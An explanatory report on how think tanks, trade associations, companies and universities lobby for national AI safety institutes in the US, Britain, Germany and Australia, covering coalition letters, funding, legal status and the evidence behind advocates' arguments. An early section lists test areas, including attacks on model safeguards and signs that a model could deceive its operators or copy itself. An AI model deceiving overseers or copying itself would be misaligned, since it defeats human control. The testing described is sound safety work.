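# How civil society, industry and academic coalitions lobby for national AI safety institutes

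## What AI safety institutes are and why they depend on political support

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises the government on its findings. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in the autumn of 2023, and other governments followed. Some institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one (the "US institute"), which is part of the Commerce Department, has been renamed twice.

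Most of these institutes are not established in law. A president, minister or cabinet decided to create them, and a successor can reverse that decision. Think tanks, companies, academics and trade associations therefore lobby governments to create the institutes and, once they exist, to fund them and write them into law.

### What an institute does

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which ministers presented to Parliament at the launch, gives the British institute three jobs: to test advanced AI systems, to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public.

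Much of the testing happens before a model is released. In this pre-deployment testing, a developer lets the institute's staff examine the model, and they try to establish what it could do if misused or acting on its own. The British government picked four areas for the first tests. Testers would measure how much a model helps someone mount a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, and examine harms to society such as manipulation and bias. They would also attack the model's safeguards, by hand or with automated tools, to see whether a determined user could get past them. Finally, they would look for signs that people might lose control of a system, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

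Companies also run such tests. The government argued that it should run its own because outsiders could not verify what the companies reported, and because tests bearing on national security require sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a technical description of their models when they released GPT-5.6 and Mythos and Fable, respectively. Both descriptions list several weaknesses that UK AISI found, but none that the US institute found. This comparison comes from *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in Transformer, an AI policy publication funded mainly by the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because government testers can also report weaknesses privately.

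A poorly designed test can miss what a model can do, so the British institute took on research into how to test models well. It also took on work on new safeguards that companies had neglected.

The US institute began with more emphasis on guidance, which companies may follow or ignore. This suits its home in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The founding announcement, the US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), said the institute would help with standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and would provide test environments for outside researchers.

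Advice to ministers is harder to observe from outside. UK AISI's links to ministers are personal as well as formal, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

### What it usually cannot do

AI safety institutes normally have no power to make a company hand over a model or to stop its release. The British government said from the start that its institute would not regulate AI, certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one.

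*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, contrasts AI safety with car safety. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. AI companies have voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the US institute, which has stopped publishing its research.

In September 2026, the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. UK AISI had no legal means of insisting on access, which showed how much it relied on goodwill. It regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

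The US government held back models in 2026, but the institute did not make those decisions. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, the institute seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company had to take it offline, yet the outcome depended on a contest for influence among White House aides, cabinet members and business leaders. No one in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to the institute.

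Some of this weakness is deliberate. A developer may show an unreleased model to scientists more readily than to a regulator who could later use the findings against it. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) raises this worry about the new German institute (DE-AISI), because the two agencies that form its core both have enforcement powers in other areas. It recommends keeping developers' confidential information away from those agencies. The argument is plausible, but a body with no powers of its own matters only as long as companies cooperate and ministers pay attention.

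### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up earlier in 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the change on 26 October. A week later, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote to a House of Lords committee about it. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023) described the move as a transition to "a more permanent structure". However, the AI Safety Institute said in an early account of its methods that it had two dozen researchers and was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it had no legal existence apart from the ministry.

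The United States announced its institute the same week, just after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Such an order directs federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. The Commerce Department said it would establish the institute within NIST to help carry out the department's duties under the order. The timing was also useful for diplomacy, since Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was at the British summit with Vice President Kamala Harris.

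Six months later, at a second summit in Seoul, governments put their support for such bodies in writing. The leaders' declaration, which the Australian government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), backs the participants' efforts "to create or expand" AI safety institutes and other relevant bodies, and promises to nurture networks between them. An annex, which the UK government published as *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), names ten countries and the European Union, including the four countries followed here: Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. In it, the leaders praise the work of creating institutes and state a "shared ambition" to build an international network.

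Neither text obliges a government to found an institute, and neither sets a date or a sum of money. Campaigners have still made good use of them, because a minister finds it awkward to disown a text that the country's leader endorsed. Pralle and colleagues describe the German decision of June 2026 as fulfilling a commitment made in Seoul, and note that it took more than two years.

Representatives of nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) lists four areas of work: research, common practices for testing, shared approaches to interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Kenya joined although it had not signed in Seoul. Germany and Italy had signed but were not founding members. Members did not need a full institute, since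 the network also accepted other government offices with a mandate for AI safety.

In December 2025 the members of the international network of AI safety institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and names Britain as coordinator. The members have continued their joint work on testing methods under the new name.

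### How a government can weaken an institute

The most visible way is to revoke the founding order. The Republicans' 2024 platform, quoted in The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), promised to repeal Biden's order on AI. Donald Trump won the election and scrapped the Biden-era rules, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026). The US institute survived under a new name but lost the duties it had been set up to support.

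A government can also weaken an institute by withholding money, which attracts less notice. The institute keeps its name and web page but cannot hire. Congress gave the US institute $10 million in its first year, and in November 2026 the Associated Press still put its allocation at $10 million a year, though the models it has to test had become far more capable. Germany has a different funding problem. Its institute opened before anyone had settled what it would cost, and in October 2026 the government told parliament that it had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or finances, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

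A government can also change an institute's mission without closing it or cutting its budget. NIST runs a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, which it founded alongside the US institute to advise on measuring AI safety. In May 2026 it removed "safety" from the consortium's name and shifted the group's focus to innovation and adoption. It is less clear how much the work will change. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six new task groups, whose subjects include testing, risks, and chemical and biological security. A stronger example came a month later, when the administration stopped the US institute from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. The administration needed no new law or budget to do this.

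### Authorisation, appropriation and statutory footing

Advocates who want to make such moves harder usually turn to the legislature. In the United States, that means two separate decisions by Congress, and the difference between them matters throughout the campaign.

An authorisation law establishes a body, sets its duties and may cap its funding. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would do this for the US institute, with a cap of $20 million. The House science committee approved the bill in June 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. Committee approval is an early step, and the cap would not by itself give the institute any money.

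The money comes through appropriation, the yearly decision on what each body may spend. According to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*, the spending act for fiscal year 2024 included $10 million to set up the US institute. Congress funded the institute without having authorised it. A body can also receive much less than the law authorises.

A body has statutory footing when a law establishes it and sets its duties, so that only the legislature can remove them. Congress created NIST by statute in 1901, so a president could not abolish it without Congress's agreement. The US institute, a small unit inside NIST, has no such protection.

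A law establishing an AI safety institute is most effective at protecting it from abolition. The law can also restrain a government that wants to change the institute's mission, provided it sets out the institute's duties in some detail. It does little to prevent a small budget, and it cannot make a president listen to the institute's advice.

### Lobbying and advocacy

In the legal sense, lobbying means direct contact with legislators or officials to influence a decision, and many countries require lobbyists to register. Germany keeps a public register for contact with its parliament and federal government. In one entry, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kira, a think tank on AI risks, says it wants the government to create an independent scientific institute, modelled on foreign ones and without regulatory tasks.

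Advocacy is broader and includes research papers, open letters, newspaper articles and conferences, which may never involve a meeting with an official. One example is *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a public position paper from Bitkom, one of Germany's largest digital industry associations. Bitkom argues that Germany is poorly prepared for the most capable models and cites the Seoul Declaration as an explicit German commitment.

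In practice the same organisations do both, often with the same text. The British trade association techUK asked for more money for UK AISI in its submission before the October 2026 Budget, then publicly welcomed the result in *Budget Bytes* (2026). A register of lobbyists therefore captures only part of a campaign, and the public letters and papers show little of what people said in meetings.

### The four institutes

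Budget figures for the institutes are not fully comparable. The Associated Press puts the British budget at about eight times the American one, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. Most of the difference comes from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, which Transformer adds to the American total. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an additional £120 million for Britain but does not give the period it covers, so it cannot simply be added to the yearly figure.

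| Country | Institute | Date | Legal basis | Latest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | November 2023 | Commerce Department decision; no authorisation | $10 million a year, per ABC News, plus the loan |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | November 2023 | Ministerial decision; part of a ministry | £66 million a year, per Pralle and colleagues; a further £120 million in the October 2026 Budget |
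| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Announcement in November 2025 | Government decision | A$29.9 million, as announced in December 2025 |
| Germany | AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI) | Decision on 8 June 2026; official launch on 31 August 2026 | National Security Council decision; permanent legal form still open | No long-term figure; outside proposals of €60 million to €75 million or more a year, per Pralle and colleagues |

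## Who lobbies for the institutes and how the coalitions are formed

The American campaign for an AI safety institute is the easiest to study from outside because its organisers published a series of coalition letters to named members of Congress, each with a full list of signatories. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit advocacy group, and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of technology companies, brought together the signatories of the October 2024 letter. These included Google, Lockheed Martin, the consumer group Public Knowledge and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The policy organisations Good Ancestors and Kira have led campaigns in Australia and Germany, respectively.

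### What each group wants from an institute

In April 2024, five organisations jointly asked Congress to fund NIST's work on AI. *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request* (2024), a press release from Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes a statement from the head of each organisation, and their reasons differ.

Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that works on the catastrophic risks of AI. He welcomed the new US institute as a sign that the country was committed to reducing AI's risks. Safety nonprofits want the government to be able to find a model's dangerous abilities, ideally before its release. Several other safety nonprofits also signed, including the research group FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

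Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge instead emphasised NIST's value as a forum where many kinds of organisation help to develop policies and guidelines. Consumer groups have an interest in such a forum because companies might otherwise write the standards for testing their own products. The American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group, also signed that April.

Trade associations support the institutes mostly for commercial reasons. Victoria Espinel of BSA, which represents software companies, said that NIST's guidance helps organisations identify and manage the risks of AI. Customers are more likely to buy products they trust, and ITI's president, Jason Oxman, made the link to sales clearer three months later when he said that the institute's work is critical to building trust in AI innovation and adoption (Gastfriend, 2024, *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups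 Call on Congress*).

Companies that use AI without building it, such as retailers or insurers, may want to know whether a system is reliable but have nobody on staff who can test it. The July 2024 letter, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (2024), made this case for businesses that cannot develop their own benchmarks. Its signatories included the National Retail Federation and Nielsen, which measures media audiences.

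Frontier developers have the most at stake because an institute tests their models. ITI has spoken for them and its other members. In June 2026 its senior vice president, Mike Flynn, asked the Senate banking committee to write the US institute into law and raise its funding. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026), he praised its assessments of frontier models and its work on security standards. The developers would get an official tester with no power to block a release, which helps explain why they could support it alongside groups that want much stricter controls.

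Universities have said the least about their motives. Carnegie Mellon University signed all four American letters discussed below, but ARI's press releases quote nobody from a university. Their most likely interest is research, since the US institute promised test environments for outside researchers when it started.

Think tanks design institutions that they want governments to adopt. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), founded by scientists in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb, helped lead the April 2024 letter. Its chief executive, Dan Correa, warned that it would be shortsighted "to pinch pennies now". In September 2026 FAS proposed an independent clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators of AI systems, so its interest in testing extends beyond a single government body.

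Many of these organisations also had a more immediate stake. The consortium that NIST founded alongside the US institute let members help develop its guidelines. Signatories of the July 2024 letter, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, told Congress that authorisation would ensure companies "continue to have a voice" in that work. The member list that NIST (2024) published in February includes Salesforce, SandboxAQ and Scale AI, and another NIST list includes ITI, FAS, FAR AI, Google and IBM. All eight signed at least one of the letters. They knew the institute's work at first hand, but they were also asking Congress to protect a body in which they had a role.

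### The two main conveners

Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023, around the time the US institute began. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* sets out ten principles, including "building regulatory muscle", avoiding regulatory capture and maintaining America's lead. This mix helps ARI talk to both safety groups and companies. ARI is a 501(c)(4) organisation, a type of nonprofit that may lobby without the limits US tax law places on charities. It has also hired Neil Hill Global Strategies, a Washington consultancy that has registered as a lobbyist with ARI as its client.

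ARI refuses money from for-profit corporations and organisations outside the United States. The donors it names are Inclusive Abundance Action, Omidyar Network, Coefficient Giving and several individuals, including both founders. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended a $3 million grant over two years for ARI's general support, as part of its programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

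Some of these donors appear elsewhere in the debate. Coefficient Giving also funds Transformer, which has argued for a stronger US institute. Readers therefore have reason not to treat Transformer and ARI as fully independent voices, though the shared funding does not make Transformer's reporting wrong. Omidyar Network helps fund The Markup, a technology news outlet. Inclusive Abundance is even more closely connected to the campaign. It or its sister group signed all four letters, so one of ARI's funders regularly appears on the lists that ARI compiles.

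ITI has different backers. Trade associations are normally funded by their members' dues, and Flynn told the Senate that ITI represents 80 companies, including chipmakers, cloud providers and "leading frontier AI labs". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) lists Google, OpenAI and Nvidia among them. The members also help shape ITI's positions. Lang (2023), who led its AI policy work, described a group of technical and policy experts from member companies that works on new questions about AI. Competing companies have therefore already bargained over a position before ITI takes it into a coalition.

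Such bargaining can fail. In September 2026 ITI urged the armed services committees to strip three bills on chip exports from the annual defence bill. Anthropic, which supported all three, resigned from ITI. ITI replied that its position reflected a broad consensus of its members, Axios reported. The dispute shows how narrow an agreement between lobbying partners can be. ITI and Anthropic had both asked Congress to authorise the US institute in 2024, and the dispute did not concern the institute.

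Working with the other camp also carries risks for a convener. *The Logic of Brokerage*, a study based on a survey of roughly 2,000 interest groups in seven European countries, found that groups which mediate between opposing positions can gain lasting advantages as political insiders but risk their reputation and their members' loyalty. ITI could lose paying members, while ARI's greater risk is losing the support of donors and allied safety groups, who may feel that it gives away too much to keep companies on board.

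### How a coalition letter is made

A letter led jointly by safety groups and technology companies can be harder to dismiss as alarmism from the former or self-interest from the latter, and each side has contacts that the other lacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and ITI led the letters of July and October 2024 together. Five groups led the April 2024 letter, with BSA representing industry. ARI's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, published when the October letter came out, promoted the breadth of the coalition, describing it as running from industry giants to leaders of the movement for AI safeguards.

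The conveners then need a text that everyone can sign, and most of the skill is in choosing what to leave out. The two authorisation letters of 2024 asked Congress to give the US institute a statutory basis. Neither took a position on whether developers should have to submit their models for testing, who should pay when an AI system causes damage, or whether states may pass AI laws. The July letter emphasised that the standards would be voluntary and that NIST is not a regulator. By October each chamber had its own bill, and the signatories endorsed the aim of both and asked Congress to reconcile them. Organisations could therefore sign and still prefer one bill over the other.

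Coalitions reuse wording from earlier letters. The April 2024 release quotes a sentence from that month's letter about giving NIST the resources to "drive responsible AI innovation", which would maintain American leadership and safeguard the future. The funding letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent two years later repeats that sentence word for word at the end of its argument. By then the presidency had changed hands and the US institute had a new name, and the 2026 letter presents the funding as a way to serve the administration's AI Action Plan. Reusing wording saves work, and an organisation that has already approved it can avoid another internal argument.

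The coalitions address their letters to the legislators who can act next. Both April letters were about funding, so they went to the leaders of the appropriations committees and of the subcommittees responsible for NIST's budget. The July 2024 letter was about authorisation, which starts in different committees. ARI and ITI addressed it to the chair and the senior opposition member of the Senate commerce committee and of the House science committee. By October both committees had approved bills, and the remaining obstacle was finding time for a vote in each full chamber, so the conveners wrote to the four party leaders in the House and the Senate. Each letter went to members of both parties, which keeps the request from looking partisan.

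Timing matters for the same reason. ARI and ITI released the July letter on a Monday. According to Gastfriend, the Senate commerce committee planned to consider several AI bills later that week, including one to authorise the institute. Legislators' staff preparing for the meeting therefore had a reason to read the letter. The October letter came out two weeks before a national election, with little of the congressional session left. Bills lapse if Congress has not passed them by the end of its two-year term, so the signatories asked for action before then. Carson called authorisation the "single most important AI policy" that lawmakers could pass by the end of the year.

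On the day of release, the conveners publish the letter with a statement from each of them, and the other signatories can tell their own followers. FAS put out a notice with long extracts from the July letter. Public Knowledge's *Letter in Support of AI Safety Institute Authorization* announced the October letter in two sentences. This difference in effort is typical of these coalitions. Signing takes an organisation very little effort, so a long list of names shows how widely organisations accept a request, but not how hard any of them will work for it.

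Most of the hard work happens in private meetings with legislators and their staff. *lukeprog's quick takes*, a forum post explaining Open Philanthropy's AI funding, argues that most concrete progress on the worst risks comes from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, and that public communications play a small part. It gives the network of AI safety institutes as one example. The post defends a funder's choices and doesn't test the claim, but it suggests that the campaign's public letters are a poor measure of its work.

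### Four lists of signatures

The table sorts the signatories of the four letters by type. Some placements are debatable. University research centres count as universities, professional societies as nonprofits, and investment firms as companies. The last column shows which of four frontier developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) signed, and the company totals include them.

| Letter | Names | Nonprofits and think tanks | Companies | Trade associations | Universities | Frontier developers |
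|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024, funding | 88 | 39 | 35 | 4 | 10 | OpenAI |
| July 2024, authorisation | 49 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 5 | Meta, OpenAI |
| October 2024, authorisation | 66 | 17 | 38 | 7 | 4 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| April 2026, funding | 26 | 17 | 4 | 2 | 3 | None |

The April 2024 letter had the most signatories and the least specific cause. It supported NIST's whole AI budget, which included the new institute. Civil-rights and consumer organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and Fight for the Future signed it, but none of them signed any of the three later letters. They may have had doubts about an institute focused on the most advanced models, or they may have had other priorities that summer.

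The coalition shifted heavily towards industry between July and October 2024, when companies and trade associations came to make up about two-thirds of the signatories. Of the 28 organisations that signed in October but not in July, 26 were companies or trade associations. Anthropic and Google were the most important, because their signatures put four leading developers behind the same request. The chipmakers AMD, Intel and Micron also joined, as did Lockheed Martin. Eleven of the July signatories dropped out, including the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit known for campaigning against extreme AI risks.

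The total of 66 overstates the number of independent supporters. Google and OpenAI signed in their own names and also belong to ITI. GitHub signed alongside its owner, Microsoft. Conveners have a reason to count each name, since "over 60" looks better in a headline, but a legislator who knows the industry will see the overlaps.

Only four companies signed the April 2026 letter, down from 35 in April 2024, which is the fairest comparison because both letters concerned NIST's funding. Workday, which sells personnel management software, was the only large one. No frontier developer signed, and neither did ITI or BSA. Nor did Microsoft or Amazon, which had signed all three letters in 2024. About 20 of the 26 signatories had also signed in April 2024, if affiliated organisations are counted as the same. Nonprofit participation held up better, with as many signing as in October 2024.

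ITI's conduct contradicts the idea that industry had turned against the US institute. ITI's Flynn asked the Senate for a law and more money only seven weeks after the April letter, so his organisation had evidently chosen to make its case separately. The earlier signatory lists also show that a missing signature does not necessarily mean opposition. Google did not sign in July 2024 but did sign in October. The Software & Information Industry Association did not sign the July letter, although the letter quoted its praise for the consortium, but it signed the next letter and the one in 2026.

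A likelier reason for the change is how ARI built the 2026 coalition. Only ARI's name heads the list, whereas in 2024 it always had a trade association as a partner. A nonprofit that takes no corporate money has less access to company lobbyists than ITI or BSA, and without such a partner it would find far fewer companies to sign. The frontier developers may also have found it more useful by then to deal with the White House directly. There is no firm evidence for either explanation. The list does show that the House appropriators, largely the same people as in 2024, received a letter with much less visible business support than the one two years before.

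### What research says about mixed coalitions

ARI and ITI hoped an unusual mix of allies would persuade Congress. Political scientists have tested that idea, and the research closest to the American case is Geoffrey Lorenz's work on congressional committees, *Prioritized Interests* (2017). It introduced a measure called interest diversity, which is the variety of industries, political causes and social identities among the organisations that take a side on a bill. A chipmaker, a retailer and a children's charity would score higher than ten chipmakers. Net interest diversity is the diversity of a bill's supporters minus that of its opponents.

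In a 2020 *Journal of Politics* paper, Lorenz then applied the measure to interest groups' positions on more than 4,700 bills between 2005 and 2014, and examined whether a committee held a markup or sent the bill forward. LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz's own summary, reports that bills with diverse support were more likely to get one of these actions. Large coalitions did somewhat worse than small ones, other things being equal. Campaign contributions from the groups involved made no detectable difference.

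The explanation is that committee time is scarce, and a chair does not want to spend it on a bill that will fail later. If retailers, universities and chipmakers all support a bill, many legislators will have someone in their district who cares about it, and the chair can take that as a sign that the bill could pass. This sign is more useful when different parties control the House, the Senate and the presidency, because a bill then has to please more people. Lorenz found that diverse coalitions were more strongly associated with success in such periods.

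On this evidence, the organisers were right to look for different kinds of partners in 2024, when control of the federal government was divided. Expanding the list that October may have helped less than the number of new names would suggest, because so many of them were technology companies. The chipmakers and the defence contractor probably added more than another software firm would have. Based on Lorenz's results, diversity would be expected to help less in 2026, when Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House.

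Lorenz's findings carry over only partly. Lorenz measured progress through committees, but the 2024 bills had cleared their committees before the October letter went out, and Congress enacted neither. The results are also correlations. A bill that offends nobody will attract diverse supporters and move easily, whether or not the supporters do anything. Because the results concern ordinary bills, they are less relevant to the April letters, which sought a share of a yearly budget that Congress has to settle anyway.

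European evidence suggests that the advice to build broad coalitions applies only to some issues. *When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Diverse coalitions were significantly more successful than uniform ones on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying. On issues that attracted little, success fell as diversity increased. Junk argues that policymakers worry about a backlash when many groups are watching, and value broad support as protection. Allies from different camps also find it easier to set aside their disagreements when they face competition. When few others are lobbying, the partners still have to compromise but gain little in return.

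AI as a whole attracts many lobbyists, but in 2024 the legal status of the AI safety institute, a small unit inside NIST, was a specialist subject. By 2026, when the government was holding back new models, far more people had reason to care about it. If Junk's pattern applies to the United States, a mixed coalition would have been most valuable just when ARI's letter had the fewest companies on it. The study is more directly relevant to the campaigns in Britain and Germany, since its sample included both countries.

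Research on government agencies suggests the opposite. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined comments that organisations had signed jointly on nearly 350 proposed federal rules. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions that contained different types of organisation, but showed no such preference for bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. Coalitions had more influence when they were large and well funded, and when the issue attracted little attention. The finding on attention conflicts with Junk's, and the finding on size conflicts with Lorenz's. Officials drafting a technical rule may respond to different things from politicians, who have to think about votes. Neither setting exactly matches that of AI safety institutes, most of which presidents and ministers created without legislation.

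An often-cited article by Nelson and Yackee (2012) also concerns agencies. Yackee (2019), in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, describes the project behind it, which covered 36 rules of the US Department of Transportation and a sample of almost 500 comments. The researchers found suggestive evidence that interest groups influence a rule before the department publishes a draft, and that early lobbying can stop unwanted rules. Dodyk's *An Informational Theory of Lobbying Coalitions* cites the article as one of several that find coalitions effective when their members are diverse and the issue is prominent. For an AI safety institute, the finding about timing may be more useful, because an organisation that helps officials design an institute has more room to shape it than one that comments on a finished plan.

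All of this research has a geographical bias. In *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano reviewed 80 articles from 1985 to 2023 and found that 41 dealt with the United States, nine with Germany, six with the United Kingdom and only one with Australia. They also found that groups join coalitions mainly because they share an outlook or because an issue is prominent, which makes the ARI-ITI partnership somewhat unusual.

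Even a well-built coalition is more likely to fail than succeed. *Lobbying and policy change*, a study of 98 issues in American politics, found that 60 percent of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Defending an existing arrangement is usually easier than changing the law, as Lorenz also points out. The US institute benefits little from this, because the executive can change the institute without a vote in Congress.

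## The arguments advocates make and how well they hold up

Advocates of AI safety institutes make six main arguments: that testing makes buyers trust AI, that a country without an institute has less say over standards, that governments need experts of their own, that advanced AI threatens national security, that an institute pays for itself, and that expertise disappears if each new government starts again. Most organisations use several of these arguments and emphasise different ones to different audiences.

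### Trust and adoption

The July 2024 letter led by ARI and ITI relies mainly on the first argument, that a permanent institute would speed up AI adoption. The reasoning is that many businesses see AI's potential but hold back because they worry about the risks of using it, and that the voluntary standards the institute develops with industry reduce those risks. The signatories quoted the US institute's own version of this reasoning, that "safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation".

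The signatories' statistical evidence for the first premise was a survey of American small businesses. They told Congress that 52 percent of respondents saw data privacy as a barrier to using AI and that 50 percent saw regulatory uncertainty as one. Both figures match the published results in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence Usage Among Small Business Owners* (2023), which covers 498 owners and executives. However, the signatories left out the most common barrier, the cost of AI tools, at 55 percent. None of the eight barriers offered in the survey concerned safety testing or whether AI systems work reliably.

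Other survey answers fit the argument even less well. Some 82 percent said their company already used technology with AI features, although the question counted everyday products such as Microsoft Office and QuickBooks. Asked what would help them most to use AI, 47 percent chose financial assistance and 34 percent chose technical assistance and training. The Bipartisan Policy Center, which commissioned the survey, concludes in *Small Businesses Matter* that small firms are in many ways leading the use of AI, whereas the letter cited the same survey as evidence that businesses were reluctant.

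The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that buyers care about safety. About six in ten respondents worried about AI's effect on their cybersecurity. Connected Commerce Council's *New Study Finds Small Business Leaders Eager to Add Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), a larger survey of 2,000 small-business leaders, found that they regarded privacy, trust and safety as top priorities. Almost half were already using AI tools despite these concerns.

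The signatories also cited a precedent, NIST's voluntary privacy framework, which one company that adopted it called a "market differentiator". That quote is from a testimonial on NIST's own website. It suggests that a voluntary standard can help a company sell its products, but it doesn't show the effect on adoption across the economy.

The argument is probably stronger for a hospital or bank deciding whether to let an AI system handle patient records or payments. A failure would be expensive, and the buyer may have no good way to test the system. A survey of small firms that use AI for accounting and marketing would not show this.

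Governments have adopted the argument regardless of the evidence. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress in January 2026 that the US institute's standards would help AI spread across many industries, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. When Australia announced its institute, industry minister Ayres (2025) promised it would "reinforce public confidence" in AI and in the bodies that govern it.

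### Why opposed groups could sign the same letter

The July letter uses some form of the word "adopt" eight times in its main text. It never mentions catastrophe, weapons or loss of control.

This let organisations agree on a request while keeping their own reasons for it. A software company could sign without conceding that its industry's products might cause a disaster, and a nonprofit that feared such a disaster could sign because the institute would test for dangerous abilities whatever Congress's reason for protecting it. The signatories acknowledged the difference, describing themselves as "focused on a wide range of AI policy goals".

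The disadvantage is that if legislators protect an institute to promote adoption, a new government can later keep the adoption work, drop the tests for dangerous abilities and still claim to be doing what the coalition asked. NIST's decision in May 2026 to steer its consortium towards innovation and adoption was a step in that direction. The letter contains little that its safety-minded signatories could cite against such a change.

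### Who writes the standards

Governments and companies around the world are developing ways to measure and test AI. Those who take part early can shape rules that others later have to follow, and an institute gives a country the experts to take part. A country without one will end up following rules that others wrote. In the October 2024 letter, which the Software & Information Industry Association published in full (SIIA, 2024), the signatories warned of "letting other countries write the rules for this powerful technology". The July letter had made clear that these countries included allies as well as adversaries.

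The international competition that advocates cite is real. China has created its own AI safety institute, as The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) points out. American legislators also treat standards as a matter of foreign policy. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, a Senate bill of February 2026 would create a coalition with allies to cooperate on AI standards and would exclude China unless it met certain trade conditions.

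It is less obvious that a country needs a separate institute to compete. NIST was setting standards long before the US institute existed. In Senator Young's office's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a collection of endorsements for the Senate bill, SIIA's Paul Lekas called NIST's international influence "unmatched" and then complained that UK AISI had ten times the US institute's staff and funding. If both statements are true, an institute's size cannot be the most important factor. Advocates could reply that NIST earned its reputation in older fields, and that testing the most advanced models requires specialists it previously lacked.

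Advocates in smaller countries argue that an institute would give their country a say in international AI policy. Fox and Leicht (2025) made this argument for Germany in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, written for the German think tank Kira. They credited UK AISI with helping to make Britain the third most important force in AI policy, and complained that Germany was still outside the international network of institutes. But Britain also hosted the first AI safety summit, so it is hard to say how much of its influence came from the institute. Germany also didn't strictly need an institute to join the network.

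A seat in the international network of AI safety institutes is worth less if the most powerful member loses interest. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the network's coordinating role as "increasingly nominal" since the United States withdrew from joint testing.

### Why governments want their own experts

Companies know their models better than outsiders do and have reasons to present them favourably, and allied governments share what suits them. A government that has to make decisions about AI therefore needs people who can examine models themselves, or at least judge what companies and allies tell them.

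Fox and Leicht wrote that it might be unrealistic to expect the United States or Britain to share findings in time, especially if the findings mainly concerned those countries' own interests. They added that foreign institutes need to know that someone in Berlin can understand the information before it makes sense to send it. They argued that the European Union's AI Office cannot fill the gap because it has no national security mandate. Good Ancestors' chief executive similarly warned in The Strategist that other countries could use Australia's dependence on them as a bargaining chip.

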